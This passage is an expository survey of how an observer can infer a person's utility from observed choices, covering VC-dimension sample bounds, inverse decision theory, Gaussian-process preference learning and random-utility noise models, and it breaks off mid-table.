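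An infinite VC dimension means that however long a questionnaire Bob demands, Alice can write one that no answers would refute. It also affects prediction. Suppose the observer sees answers to randomly drawn questions and wants to predict the answers to new ones from the same source. She would like to know in advance how many answers will make her wrong on at most, say, 5% of new questions, with 95% confidence, whatever the person's preferences and wherever the questions come from. A theory for which such a number always exists is learnable, and in 1989 Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that a theory is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For error rate ε and probability of failure δ, the number needed is of the order of

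(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 10 states and ε and δ both set to 5%, the number of choices needed is about 260 for expected utility and at least 5,000 for Choquet expected utility, each multiplied by some constant. Under max–min with three or more states, no number of choices is enough. An observer could fit every answer she has seen and still predict badly, which is known as overfitting.

This is compatible with *Recovering Utility*, whose convergence theorem covers max–min preferences. Under that theorem, the estimates for any particular person eventually come as close as the observer likes, but no single number of choices is enough for everyone. Someone studying max–min choosers can therefore expect the estimates to converge, but can't say in advance how many choices that will take.

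The observer can also get a guarantee by assuming more. For example, the VC dimension is finite if she assumes that the person's set of probabilities has at most a fixed number of corners. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) studies people who choose between streams of payments over T periods. If the observer allows any weighting of the periods, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. If she assumes one of the standard formulas for discounting later payments, it grows only with the logarithm of T. The number of unknown parameters in a theory doesn't reliably indicate its VC dimension, since some theories with a single unknown parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

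Chase and Prasad also find that an observer who can pick her own questions needs far fewer answers. If she only wants to know one person's probability of rain, she can ask whether the person would rather bet on rain or on a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. If the person picks rain, she next offers a lottery with a 75% chance. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow the probability to within 0.001.

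### When the person makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the person never chooses against her own preferences. If she sometimes does, there may be no utility that fits all her choices, but the observer can pick the one that contradicts the fewest. The 2017 paper by Chambers and colleagues shows that this still leads to the true ranking if the person is more likely than not to choose the act she prefers, the questions are random pairs from the whole range of acts, and the observer has excluded rankings like the swinging ones. The observer doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes, or on which pairs.

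*Recovering Utility* adds a bound on the error. Here an act is a list of payments, one for each state, and its utility is the certain payment that the person finds equally good. After n choices, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observer's estimate is nowhere further from the true utility than

C (K √(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D),

where V is the VC dimension, C and K are constants, and D depends on the number of states. For a fixed δ, the bound is of the order of (V/n) to the power 1/(2D). To halve it, the observer must multiply the number of choices by 2 to the power 2D, which is 16 when D = 2 and 256 when D = 4. If she starts with 1,000 choices, she needs 16,000 in the first case and 256,000 in the second.

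The bound requires several assumptions:

- The VC dimension is finite.
- The observer draws the acts independently at random, and no region of acts is too rare.
- The person chooses the act she prefers with a probability that stays above some fixed number greater than 1/2, however close the two acts are.
- Either there is a common limit on how fast utility can change as payments change, or doubling every payment in an act doubles its utility.

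The third assumption is the hardest to accept, because someone who can barely tell two acts apart will probably choose between them almost at random. The usual models of choice errors also imply this.

In the theorem, D is twice the number of states when doubling the payments doubles the utility, and equal to the number of states when there is a limit on how fast utility changes. However, the proof of the second case also gives twice the number of states, so it seems safer to use that for both. With two states, D is then 4, and halving the bound takes 256 times as much data.

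Few random questions can distinguish two similar utilities. Suppose (6, 2) is worth $3.60 for certain under one utility and $3.80 under another. The two utilities predict different choices between (6, 2) and a certain $3.70, and between pairs very close to that one, but they predict the same choice for most random pairs. With two states, halving the gap between the utilities makes questions that separate them about 16 times rarer. Because the person makes mistakes, the observer also has to distinguish a real pattern from chance, and an effect a sixteenth of the size takes 16², or 256, times as many observations to detect.

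This is an upper bound, so the real error may be much smaller and may fall faster. The constants depend on the setting and the theorem doesn't specify them, so an observer can't use it to calculate how many choices she needs. The theorem also assumes that questions are drawn at random, and she can usually do better by picking informative ones.

### What makes a choice informative

People seem to have good intuitions about how much a choice reveals about a preference. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave students at Carnegie Mellon University 47 cards, each showing someone's choice among up to five bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. They gave the highest rank to a card on which someone took X alone when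 she could have had A, B, C or D. They gave a much lower rank to one on which someone took a bag with X, A, B and C over a bag with only D. Almost anyone would make that second choice to get more candy.

Jern and colleagues compared the rankings with those of a model that works backwards from a choice to the utilities behind it. The model assumes that the utility of a bag is the sum of the utilities of its candies, and that people usually, but not always, take the bag with the highest utility. It then applies Bayes' rule:

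probability of utilities given the choice = probability of the choice given those utilities × prior probability of the utilities / overall probability of the choice.

In their simplified example, each candy has a utility of either 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected utility of X is 1.40 before anyone makes a choice. The model gives these values afterwards:

| The person takes | and leaves | Expected utility of X |
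|---|---|---|
| A and X | B and X | 1.40 |
| A and X | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, B | 1.56 |

We learn nothing about X from the first choice, because she gets X either way. In the second, she may have wanted A in particular or just more candy. The last choice is the most informative because she turned down two alternatives to get X alone.

The rank correlation between the model's ranking and the students' average ranking was 0.98, where 1 means identical orders. Another group of students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. These students agreed less with each other, and the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the model compared cards.

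The model needs both the probability of the choice for someone who likes X best and how surprising the choice is overall. A version that used only the first would treat taking X over A as stronger evidence of liking X than taking X over both A and B, because a choice between fewer options is more probable. This version had a correlation of −0.51 for the candy cards. A version that used only how surprising the choice was reached 0.74. It went wrong on cards where X was in every bag, because picking one particular bag out of four is unlikely but is no evidence about whether the person likes X. The students differed from the full model in one respect: they ranked cards with only one bag lowest, below cards with X in every bag, although neither kind is informative. Perhaps it was more obvious that someone with a single bag hadn't really chosen.

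The experiment tests how people infer preferences from other people's choices, and the choosers were hypothetical, so it can't show whether those inferences are right about real people. But the experiment isn't needed to support the principle that a choice is informative to the extent that people with other preferences would have chosen differently.

### Why uncertain decisions reveal more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that a person's preferences can be easier to learn when she is unsure what each option leads to than when she knows exactly. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test for a dangerous disease, so we learn nothing from that decision about how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. If the traveller has symptoms and no test result, officials with different values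 may decide differently, so we can learn about an official's values from the decision.

They study this in a setting called inverse decision theory, where someone repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which will turn out to be correct. Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The shop clerk faces such a choice when the inspection desk is closed and she can only refund or refuse. With the utilities in her table, refunding is better when her probability of a defect is at least 1/3. A clerk who minded refusing a valid claim less would have a higher threshold. The decision involves four utilities, but once a zero and a unit are chosen, only the threshold affects what she does, so the observer has to find only the threshold.

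Suppose the clerk refuses whenever the probability of a defect is 0.30 or less and refunds whenever it is 0.36 or more. Her threshold is then between 0.30 and 0.36. If every item that comes back is obviously defective or obviously fine, she always refunds the first kind and refuses the second, and her threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. No amount of data would help. If there are enough uncertain cases, the observer finds the threshold to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions is at least

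ln(2/δ) / (p ε),

where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. The observer fails only if she sees no case within ε of the threshold on one side or the other, and the formula makes that unlikely. If the probabilities of a defect are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes about 740. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

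Here the observer needs only twice as much data to halve the error, compared with 256 times as much above. But this task is much easier, because there is only one number to find and the clerk always follows her threshold.

Uncertainty also helps the observer learn from some people who don't decide well. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, she can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone, and then find the doctor's threshold with the same number of decisions as before. If she doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, she may still find the threshold, but the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes four times the data. When the right decision is always obvious, it is hard to imagine a realistic mistake. The doctor would have to randomly leave some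 obvious heart attacks untreated, or never treat them at all.

An observer can use the method to check for unequal treatment. If a doctor's threshold differs between patients with and without insurance, the doctor is weighing the same two mistakes differently for the two groups.

The main weakness is that the observer must know each patient's probability of a heart attack, and the doctor must judge those probabilities correctly from whatever information she uses. The method therefore assumes the person's beliefs and learns only her utility. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that people maximise expected utility, and acknowledge that this may not be true.

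### Watching someone who is still learning

So far we have assumed that the person knows what she likes, but someone new to a film service may not. She tries a few genres, finds that she enjoys thrillers, and then watches mostly thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from her choices without seeing how much she enjoys each film.

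Her regret, the total enjoyment she misses by not choosing the best option every time, measures how well she learns. If the observer assumes only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, her choices can't reveal more than her favourite. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She may get 1 unit of enjoyment from thrillers and none from comedies, or 0.5 from each. She makes the same choices and has no regret in both cases. However long the observer watches, any estimate must be wrong in one of the cases by at least half the distance between the two possibilities.

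The observer can still choose well for the viewer. If enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1 and the observer picks whatever the viewer picked last time, the observer's regret is at most 1 more than the viewer's. But the observer wouldn't know what to suggest if there were no thrillers left.

An observer can learn more from a viewer who keeps choosing some things she likes less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a viewer who picks each option with a probability that rises exponentially with how much she currently expects to enjoy it, and whose expectations gradually become accurate. The observer can then infer how much she likes each option from how often she picks it. If she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the differences between the logarithms of these shares put thrillers about 0.7 units above comedies, and comedies about 1.1 above documentaries.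 The observer has to know how strongly the viewer's choices respond to enjoyment, because that sets the unit. If the viewer learns fast enough, the observer's average error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) gives a more positive result for learners with low regret. It shows that an observer can, in the limit, recover the exact values of all the options from a natural class of these learners, because they explore. The viewer who watched a thriller every night had no regret, but only because she happened to start with something she liked at least as much as anything else. Someone who doesn't know what she likes has to try other genres, and she will usually need more tries to rule out one that is nearly as good as her favourite. An observer can use the number of tries to estimate how much less she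 likes that genre.

This creates a conflict between the learner's interests and the observer's. The same paper shows that, with two options, the observer's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the learner's regret, so to halve the error, the observer must watch a learner with four times the regret.

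## Fitting a utility over acts to observed choices

Convergence theorems describe what happens as a record of choices grows, but an observer with only thirty choices still needs to make predictions. Many utilities fit so short a record, and they imply different choices from menus the person hasn't faced yet. A Bayesian observer keeps every utility that fits and weights its predictions by how plausible it was before any choices were observed. This method is simplest when the person has one utility and never chooses against it.

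### Three acts and six orders

Suppose there are three acts, a, b and c, and the person is never indifferent between any two of them. Her ranking, from best to worst, could be abc, acb, bac, bca, cab or cba. If the learner, usually a computer program, has no reason to favour any of these, it gives each a probability of 1/6. These probabilities are its prior.

Now she chooses a over b. The likelihood is the probability of that choice under each order. Since she makes no errors, it is 1 for abc, acb and cab, and 0 for the other three. By Bayes' rule, the learner drops the orders that contradict the choice and gives each remaining order a posterior probability of 1/3. Two of the remaining orders, abc and acb, put a above c, so the probability that she prefers a to c is 2/3.

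After she chooses a over b, the chance that a beats c rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The learner can infer this from a choice that didn't involve c because an act that has beaten one rival is more likely to be good. For the same reason, the chance that b beats c falls to 1/3. If she next faces all three acts, she will take a with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3.

A choice from a larger menu counts as several comparisons. If she chooses a when all three acts are available, only the orders abc and acb remain. If she chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, no order remains and the method gives no answer. The learner therefore needs a likelihood that is never zero if her choices may contain errors.

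Counting orders soon becomes impractical, since ten acts have 3,628,800 possible orders. It also ignores how similar acts are to each other. Suppose a fourth act, d, appears after she has chosen a over b. The learner assigns a 2/3 chance that she prefers a to d, even if d is almost identical to b. To do better, the learner needs information about which acts are alike.

### Writing an act as a list of numbers

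Benavoli and colleagues describe the outcome in each state with a few numbers and join the numbers for all the states into one list. In the shop clerk example, suppose a refund costs the shop €10 and an inspection costs €2. The first number in each outcome below is the shop's cash flow, and the second is 1 if the shop has kept to its returns policy or 0 if it hasn't.

| Act | Item defective | Item working |
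|---|---|---|
| Refund | −10, 1 | −10, 0 |
| Refuse | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Inspect | −12, 1 | −2, 1 |

Refunding becomes the list (−10, 1, −10, 0), and v becomes a function of four numbers. The blocks always come in the same order, so the learner can distinguish losing €10 on a defective item from losing €10 on a working one. The list contains no probabilities. The clerk's beliefs affect v, but the learner doesn't have to know them.

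Two acts with the same list must have the same utility. If the clerk cares whether the customer is a regular and the list leaves that out, no amount of data will correct the mistake.

### Gaussian processes

The learner now needs a prior over functions instead of a prior over orders. A Gaussian process is one. For any finite set of acts, it gives their utilities a joint normal distribution, so each utility on its own follows a bell curve. A function called the kernel sets how closely the utilities of two acts go together. A common choice is

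k(x, y) = exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2ℓᵢ²),

where xᵢ is the ith number in the list for act x. The length-scale ℓᵢ determines how much two acts can differ in that number before their utilities are almost unrelated. With this kernel, every utility has variance 1, and k(x, y) is the correlation between the utilities of x and y. Fixing the variance loses nothing here, because multiplying all utilities by ten would not change any error-free choice. The average is usually set at 0.

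We can now return to the three acts. After the person chooses a over b, the chance that a beats c is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the differences v(a) − v(b) and v(a) − v(c). The covariance of these differences is k(a, a) + k(b, c) − k(a, c) − k(b, a). In the table, acts that resemble each other have a correlation of 0.8 and other acts have a correlation of 0.

| Acts that resemble each other | ρ | Chance that a beats c |
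|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| b and c | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| a and c | 0.22 | 0.57 |

When no acts are alike, a has a 2/3 chance of beating c, as before. If c resembles b, which has just lost to a, then c will probably lose to a too. If c resembles a, the odds between them are close to even, although c now has an 86% chance of beating b.

The covariance formula works for any two pairs of acts, and Houlsby and colleagues used it in 2011 to define a "preference kernel". With it, the learner can treat each pair of acts as a single item and predict which act the person will choose. Many machine learning methods classify pairs without assuming a utility, but they need a lot of data to learn that preferences are transitive. The preference kernel gives intransitive preferences a probability of zero from the start.

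*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* applies the method to a simulated woman's preferences about room temperature. Her utility has three peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. The data are 19 comparisons between whole-degree temperatures from 10 to 25 °C, and the length-scale is 1.5 degrees. With this length-scale, the utilities of temperatures one degree apart have a correlation of 0.80, falling to 0.41 at two degrees and 0.004 at five.

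None of the 19 comparisons involves 17 or 18 degrees, and the learner can't determine whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, it correctly infers with near certainty that she prefers 20, although she has still never compared those two temperatures. A weighted sum of an option's features, the form economists often assume for utility, could not fit her choices because it could only rise or fall steadily with temperature.

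In a similar simulation, Benavoli and colleagues encode each act as a number between 1 and 9 and fit a utility first to 8 comparisons, then to 30. After 30, the posterior mean gives the same preferences as the true utility, but the two curves differ because the person's choices depend only on the order of the utilities.

These examples are much easier than most real problems because they describe each option with a single number. Suppose two acts differ by one length-scale in every number on their lists. Their utilities have a correlation of 0.61 if the lists have one number, 0.14 if they have four, as the clerk's do, and 0.007 if they have ten. With long lists, the learner can therefore generalize from a choice only to acts that match the observed options in almost every respect. The learner can reduce this problem by estimating the length-scales, picking those that make the observed choices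 most probable. A number with a very long length-scale hardly affects the utility.

### Computing the posterior

The learner starts with a Gaussian prior over the utilities v(a) and v(b), centred on zero and equally spread in every direction. When the person chooses a over b, the learner rules out all values where v(b) is larger than v(a). This cuts the Gaussian in half along the line where the two are equal, so the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Each further choice makes another straight cut through zero, leaving a wedge with as many dimensions as there are acts. The arcsine formula gives the wedge's prior probability after two cuts, but no general formula exists for dozens of them.

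The picture also shows why this model can't learn that someone is indifferent. Utilities that make two acts exactly equal lie on a line, and a line has no area, so the prior gives it a probability of zero.

Learners approximate the posterior in several ways:

- Laplace's approximation finds the highest point of the posterior and fits a bell curve with the same curvature there. The learner first has to smooth each cliff into a steep slope.
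- Expectation propagation looks for a bell curve whose mean and spread match those of the posterior.
- Variational methods search for the bell curve that is closest to the posterior on a standard measure of the difference between distributions.
- Sampling produces a large collection of utilities that fit every choice.

To sample utilities that fit all the choices, the tutorial starts with one that fits, draws a second from the prior, and considers mixtures of the two that trace out an ellipse. It then calculates which points on the ellipse fit all the choices and picks one at random, so it never has to discard a draw. For the room temperatures, it drew 60,000 utilities this way. The simplest method, drawing utilities from the prior and discarding those that contradict a choice, would be slower because after dozens of choices it would discard nearly all of them.

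The posterior is lopsided, so sampling is more accurate than approximating it with a symmetric bell curve, but it takes longer. The extra accuracy may not matter much in practice, and having some measure of uncertainty is apparently more important than having exactly the right one. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine assistant learned from 30 slightly noisy choices, then had to carry out its own suggestion, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person. Laplace's approximation, expectation propagation and sampling led to similar decisions. An assistant that kept only the single most probable utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never left the decision to the person.

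With m items of training data, computing time grows with m³ and memory with m², so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long and needs a hundred times the memory. For large datasets, such as film ratings, learners summarise the data with a smaller set of representative points, which makes the time grow roughly in proportion to m.

### Learning v directly or imposing expected utility

The model so far does not assume that the person maximises expected utility. Adding this assumption means writing v(x) as Σ p(s) u(x(s)) and learning the probabilities p and the utility u of outcomes. For any given p, a Gaussian process prior on u makes v a Gaussian process too, so the assumption amounts to choosing a particular kernel for v. A weaker assumption is that v is a sum of separate utilities for each state, which is enough for Savage's sure-thing principle to hold.

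| Assumption about v | Kernel for acts x and y | A choice carries over to acts with |
|---|---|---|
| v is smooth | k(x, y) | similar outcomes in every state |
| v is a sum over states | Σₛ kₛ(x(s), y(s)) | a similar outcome in the same state |
| v is an expected utility | Σₛ Σₜ p(s) p(t) k(x(s), y(t)) | a similar outcome in any state |

Suppose the woman who buys rain tickets and dry tickets thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. If a learner imposes expected utility with these probabilities, (6, 2) and (2, 6) must have the same utility, even before it observes any choices. If it assumes only smoothness, with length-scales of $2, the utilities of these acts have a correlation of 0.02, so it has to learn about them almost separately and needs more data.

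In return, fitting v doesn't require assuming that taste is state-independent, and it can learn from people who follow more cautious rules. Benavoli and colleagues mention the lower prevision, which works like max–min expected utility. Someone who follows it and thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6 would rather bet $10 on a fair coin than on either rain or dry weather. No single probability of rain fits both preferences, but v can give the coin bet the highest value.

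A learner who fits the utility over acts, v, directly cannot separate the person's beliefs from their tastes, so an adviser could not replace those beliefs with better ones. Fitting the expected-utility formula does separate them, provided that the person's tastes do not depend on which state occurs.

Whether the formula is worth imposing depends on how well people fit it. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, compared structured and flexible learners on lotteries with two prizes and stated probabilities, so there were no beliefs to learn. The structured learners used cumulative prospect theory, which resembles expected utility but lets people distort the stated probabilities. To see how much each learner could fit, the researchers simulated 100 ways of valuing lotteries, requiring only that a lottery's value lie between its prizes and never fall when a prize or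 the chance of the larger prize rises. The table gives each learner's squared error on new lotteries as a share of the error from using the average payout.

| Learner | 50 training lotteries | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Prospect theory, three parameters | 0.127 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Prospect theory, two parameters | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.582 |

The Gaussian process could learn almost any of the simulated valuations, and it improved with more data. The two-parameter formula fitted most of them badly and hardly improved with more data. But when Fudenberg and colleagues used real valuations of 25 lotteries by 179 people, the two methods predicted about equally well. The formula's success is therefore evidence that people's valuations follow something like it, while the Gaussian process's success isn't, because it would have fitted nearly anything.

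A learner may not have to choose a structure in advance. Fudenberg and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write prediction programs. On the simulated valuations, it used a formula from the same family as prospect theory 92% of the time when it couldn't run code, but only 10% of the time when it could test its programs on the data. On the real valuations, it used such a formula every time, whether or not it could test them.

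### Acts unlike any in the data

Structure matters more when the learner has to predict choices between unfamiliar acts. If an act is far from everything in the record, its kernel correlations with the recorded acts are almost zero, so the learner falls back on its prior, a utility of 0, give or take 1. Suppose the ticket buyer has only chosen between acts that pay up to $10, and the learner puts the utility of (8, 8) at about 1.5. If she is offered a choice between (8, 8) and (100, 100), the learner predicts only a 7% chance that she will take (100, 100), because it treats that as an average act.

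The expected-utility formula lets the learner predict choices between new combinations of familiar outcomes. Once it knows the buyer's probabilities and her utilities for $2 and $8, it can predict her choices between all acts that pay those amounts. The formula doesn't give her utility for $100, which the learner still has to extrapolate from the amounts in the record. Assuming a functional form such as u(z) = z^α makes that possible, but a Gaussian process for u would again fall back on its prior.

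In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured how well different learning methods perform on new data. They collected lottery valuations from 44 groups of experimental subjects and fitted expected utility, prospect theory and two flexible methods: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression. Kernel regression uses the same formula as the mean prediction of a Gaussian process fitted to numerical valuations.

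When the researchers trained and tested within a single group, each flexible method beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times that of the random forest, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

The economic models were more reliable than the flexible methods when trained on one group and tested on another. Andrews and colleagues divided each error by the lowest error that any of their methods achieved when fitted to the new group's own data. At the 5th percentile, this ratio was 1.02 for both prospect theory and the random forest. At the 95th percentile, it was 2.62 for prospect theory and 6.42 for the random forest. The gap almost disappeared when both groups had valued the same lotteries, so the flexible methods' larger errors seem to come from new lotteries rather than new people. Training on three groups instead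 of one also narrowed the gap.

### Utilities with a built-in shape

A learner can avoid the worst predictions about new acts without adopting a full formula. If acts pay money, the learner can require v to increase with each payment, which rules out every utility that ranks (8, 8) above (100, 100).

Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, builds this requirement into a neural network whose output is concave and always rises with the amount of each good. Her algorithm, PEARL, fits the network to purchases by repeating two steps. It first finds the cheapest bundle that is at least as good as the one the shopper bought, according to the current estimate of the shopper's utility. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce the gap between that bundle's cost and what the shopper paid. The gap is zero when the estimate is right, because a shopper who gets the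 most utility she can for her money couldn't have got the same utility for less.

The ticket buyer whose choices were consistent bought r = 6 rain tickets and d = 2 dry tickets for 10 tokens when rain tickets cost 1 token and dry tickets cost 2. With the prices reversed, she bought r = 2 and d = 3 for 7 tokens.

| Candidate utility | Cheapest equally good act, day 1 | Cheapest equally good act, day 2 | Total gap |
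|---|---|---|---|
| r + d | (8, 0), for 8 | (0, 5), for 5 | 4 |
| the smaller of r + 2d − 8 and 2r + d − 7 | (6, 2), for 10 | (2, 3), for 7 | 0 |

The second candidate is the utility that Afriat's method gave for this record. Afriat's utilities are made of flat pieces with sharp edges, whereas Grześkiewicz's network can fit smooth ones. The network predicted purchases almost exactly for simulated shoppers who made no errors. On noisy data, it predicted demand much better than standard machine-learning methods.

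She applied PEARL to goods whose value is certain, but the same mathematics applies to tickets that pay in different states. By Afriat's theorem, assuming a concave utility does no harm when the choices are purchases at fixed prices. On other menus the assumption could be wrong, for instance about someone who enjoys risk. PEARL also produces a single utility and doesn't measure how many others would fit the same choices. Knowing that more money is better doesn't determine how the buyer would choose between (100, 0) and (40, 40) if both are far outside the range of the recorded choices.

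### Mistakes where most is at stake

A learner can predict most of a person's choices and still be a poor substitute for her. Suppose the shop wants a simple rule to handle returns when the clerk is away. There are three equally common kinds of return, and no simple rule gets all three right. Two rules each agree with the clerk two thirds of the time, but one wrongly refuses a kind of return in which the item is defective, and the other wrongly refunds a kind in which the item works.

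With the clerk's utilities, refusing a valid claim gives −10 instead of 6, a loss of 16. Refunding an invalid claim gives 0 instead of 8, a loss of 8. The first rule therefore loses 5.3 per return on average, and the second loses 2.7. As with the clerk's refund threshold, the learner can't discover this from her decisions on items whose condition she knows. It can't discover it from the fitted v either, because without errors in her choices, the sizes of the gaps in v come partly from the kernel.

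Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, study this problem for rules that can't match every decision. They prove that a learner who sees only the best decision in each case, or only comparisons between decisions in the same case, may pick a rule that is worse than the best available one by an amount that doesn't shrink with more data. They solve this by having the learner ask about several cases at once. For example, it could ask the clerk to imagine one customer with a defective item and another with a working one, and say whether she would rather refund both or refuse both. She would choose to refund both, which is worth 6 + 0 = 6, over refusing both, which is worth −10 + 8 = −2, so the learner can infer that wrongly refusing is the worse mistake.

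A single uncertain case can serve the same purpose. If an item is equally likely to be defective or working, and the clerk can only refund or refuse, she weighs the same four utilities, each multiplied by a half.

Bhatia and colleagues show that if each question covers k cases, the extra loss from not knowing the utilities falls in proportion to 1/k. The learner only has to work out the person's utility for the cases in its sample. But the questions get harder as k grows. Someone directly comparing two rules for labelling a million images would have to weigh two sets of a million decisions against each other. Bhatia and colleagues expect that answers to such large questions could be biased or noisy, and leave that trade-off for future work.

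## Mistakes, hesitation and the meaning of the scale

People sometimes choose against their own preferences. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that when people face the same choice between lotteries again, they choose the same option only about 75–85% of the time. If a learner allows for no errors, a single cycle of choices rules out every ranking. The learner therefore needs a model of how errors arise, and that model also turns an order of acts into a scale.

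### Three models of hesitation

In a random utility model, each act's utility gets a random addition, called noise, every time the person faces a menu, and she takes the act with the highest total. She picks x over y when v(x) + n(x) is larger than v(y) + n(y), where n is the noise. Louis Thurstone used Gaussian noise in 1927. If the noise on each act is independent and has standard deviation σ, the difference between the two has standard deviation √2σ, and

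P(x over y) = Φ((v(x) − v(y)) / (√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the probit model. If x is better by 1 and σ = 1, she takes x with probability Φ(0.71), or about 76% of the time.

The Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, gives a simpler formula called the logit model:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(x) − v(y)) / s)),

where s sets the size of the noise. The logarithm of the odds that she picks x is then just the utility gap divided by s. For pairs of acts, this is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. On a larger menu, she takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(v(x)/s).

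The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model without randomness in 1956, in which a person can't tell two acts apart if their utilities are too close. In the version that Benavoli and colleagues use, she accepts only the better act if the utilities differ by more than a threshold, and otherwise accepts both.

| Utility gap | Gaussian noise, σ = 1: takes the better act | Gumbel noise, s = 1: takes the better act | Threshold of 1 |
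|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | accepts both |
| 0.5 | 64% | 62% | accepts both |
| 1 | 76% | 73% | accepts both |
| 2 | 92% | 88% | accepts only the better act |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | accepts only the better act |

The Gumbel percentages are lower partly because Gumbel noise with s = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.28.

A threshold can make choices look inconsistent. Suppose acts a, b and c have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and the threshold is 1. The person accepts both acts from {a, b} and both from {b, c}, but only c from {a, c}. When all three are available, she accepts b and c and rejects a. This violates condition β, so she can't simply be accepting the acts with the highest utility. A single utility function still explains her choices if the learner includes the threshold.

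Benavoli and colleagues point out that a threshold can also produce noisy data. If an experimenter makes this person choose between two acts she can't tell apart, she may pick at random and choose differently the next time. The probit model then describes the errors that the forced choice creates.

To add noise to the Gaussian process method, the learner replaces each 0 or 1 in the likelihood with a probability from the probit formula. A cycle such as a over b, b over c and c over a is now possible. If the three acts have equal utilities, this cycle has a probability of 1/8, so a learner that sees it will tend to estimate that their utilities are close.

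### How noise gives the utility a scale

Suppose someone who buys lunch at the same counter every day chooses soup over salad 76% of the time and salad over a sandwich 92% of the time. Inverting the probit formula with σ = 1 gives a utility gap of 1 between soup and salad and a gap of 2 between salad and sandwich. An ordinal utility can't express that the second gap is twice the first. Only the zero and the unit of the scale remain free, and σ sets the unit, so with σ = 2 the gaps would be 2 and 4.

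If she never made errors, she would always take soup over salad and salad over a sandwich, and the learner could infer only the order. Her errors let it also infer the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but only if it assumes a model of the noise. The second gap is 2.1 times the first under the logit model, compared with 2 times under the probit model. The models disagree more about choices that are nearly certain. An act she takes 99.9% of the time is better by 4.4 times the gap between soup and salad under the probit model, and by 6 times that gap under the logit model.

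The learner can test the assumption by observing how often the person takes soup over a sandwich. Because the utility gaps must add up, the first two percentages imply a rate for this choice, which is 98.3% under the probit model and 97.3% under the logit model. Telling these apart would take around a thousand choices between soup and a sandwich.

Both models also assume the noise is the same for every pair. If soup and salad are harder to compare, so that the noise is twice as large for that pair, the gap between them is 2 and the two gaps are equal. For this reason, some of the models Chen and Liu review let the spread of the noise vary between decisions.

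A learner that assumes nothing about the noise can't even be sure of the order of the utilities. Suppose b is better than a by 0.5, and the noise shifts the comparison by 1 towards a on 60% of occasions and by 1.5 towards b on the other 40%. The noise averages zero, but a seems better by 0.5 on 60% of occasions, so the person chooses a more often even though b is better.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, show that the time people take to choose can replace assumptions about the distribution of the noise. People tend to decide faster when one act seems much better than the other. In the example, she would choose a slowly, because it is only ever ahead by 0.5, and b quickly, because it is ahead by 2 when she chooses it. An observer can conclude that a is better if, for every time limit, the person picks a within the limit more often than she picks b. Differences of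 at least any given size must then favour a more often than b, so the average difference favours a. Standard models of choice in economics and psychology produce data that meet this condition.

### Combining noise with lotteries

Ramsey's method gives utility a cardinal scale in another way, by finding lotteries that a person considers as good as a guaranteed outcome. Chen and Liu combine it with Gumbel noise. In their model, the logit formula gives the probability that someone picks one lottery over another, with the lotteries' expected utilities in place of v(x) and v(y). They fix the utility of the smallest payment at 0 and of the largest at 1. This sets the unit, so the learner has to estimate the size of the noise along with the utility.

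Suppose the payments run from $0 to $100, and the learner is used to estimate the person's utility for $40. It offers the person many choices between $40 for certain and a lottery that pays $100 or nothing.

| Chance of $100 in the lottery | She takes the $40 | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 27% | −1 |

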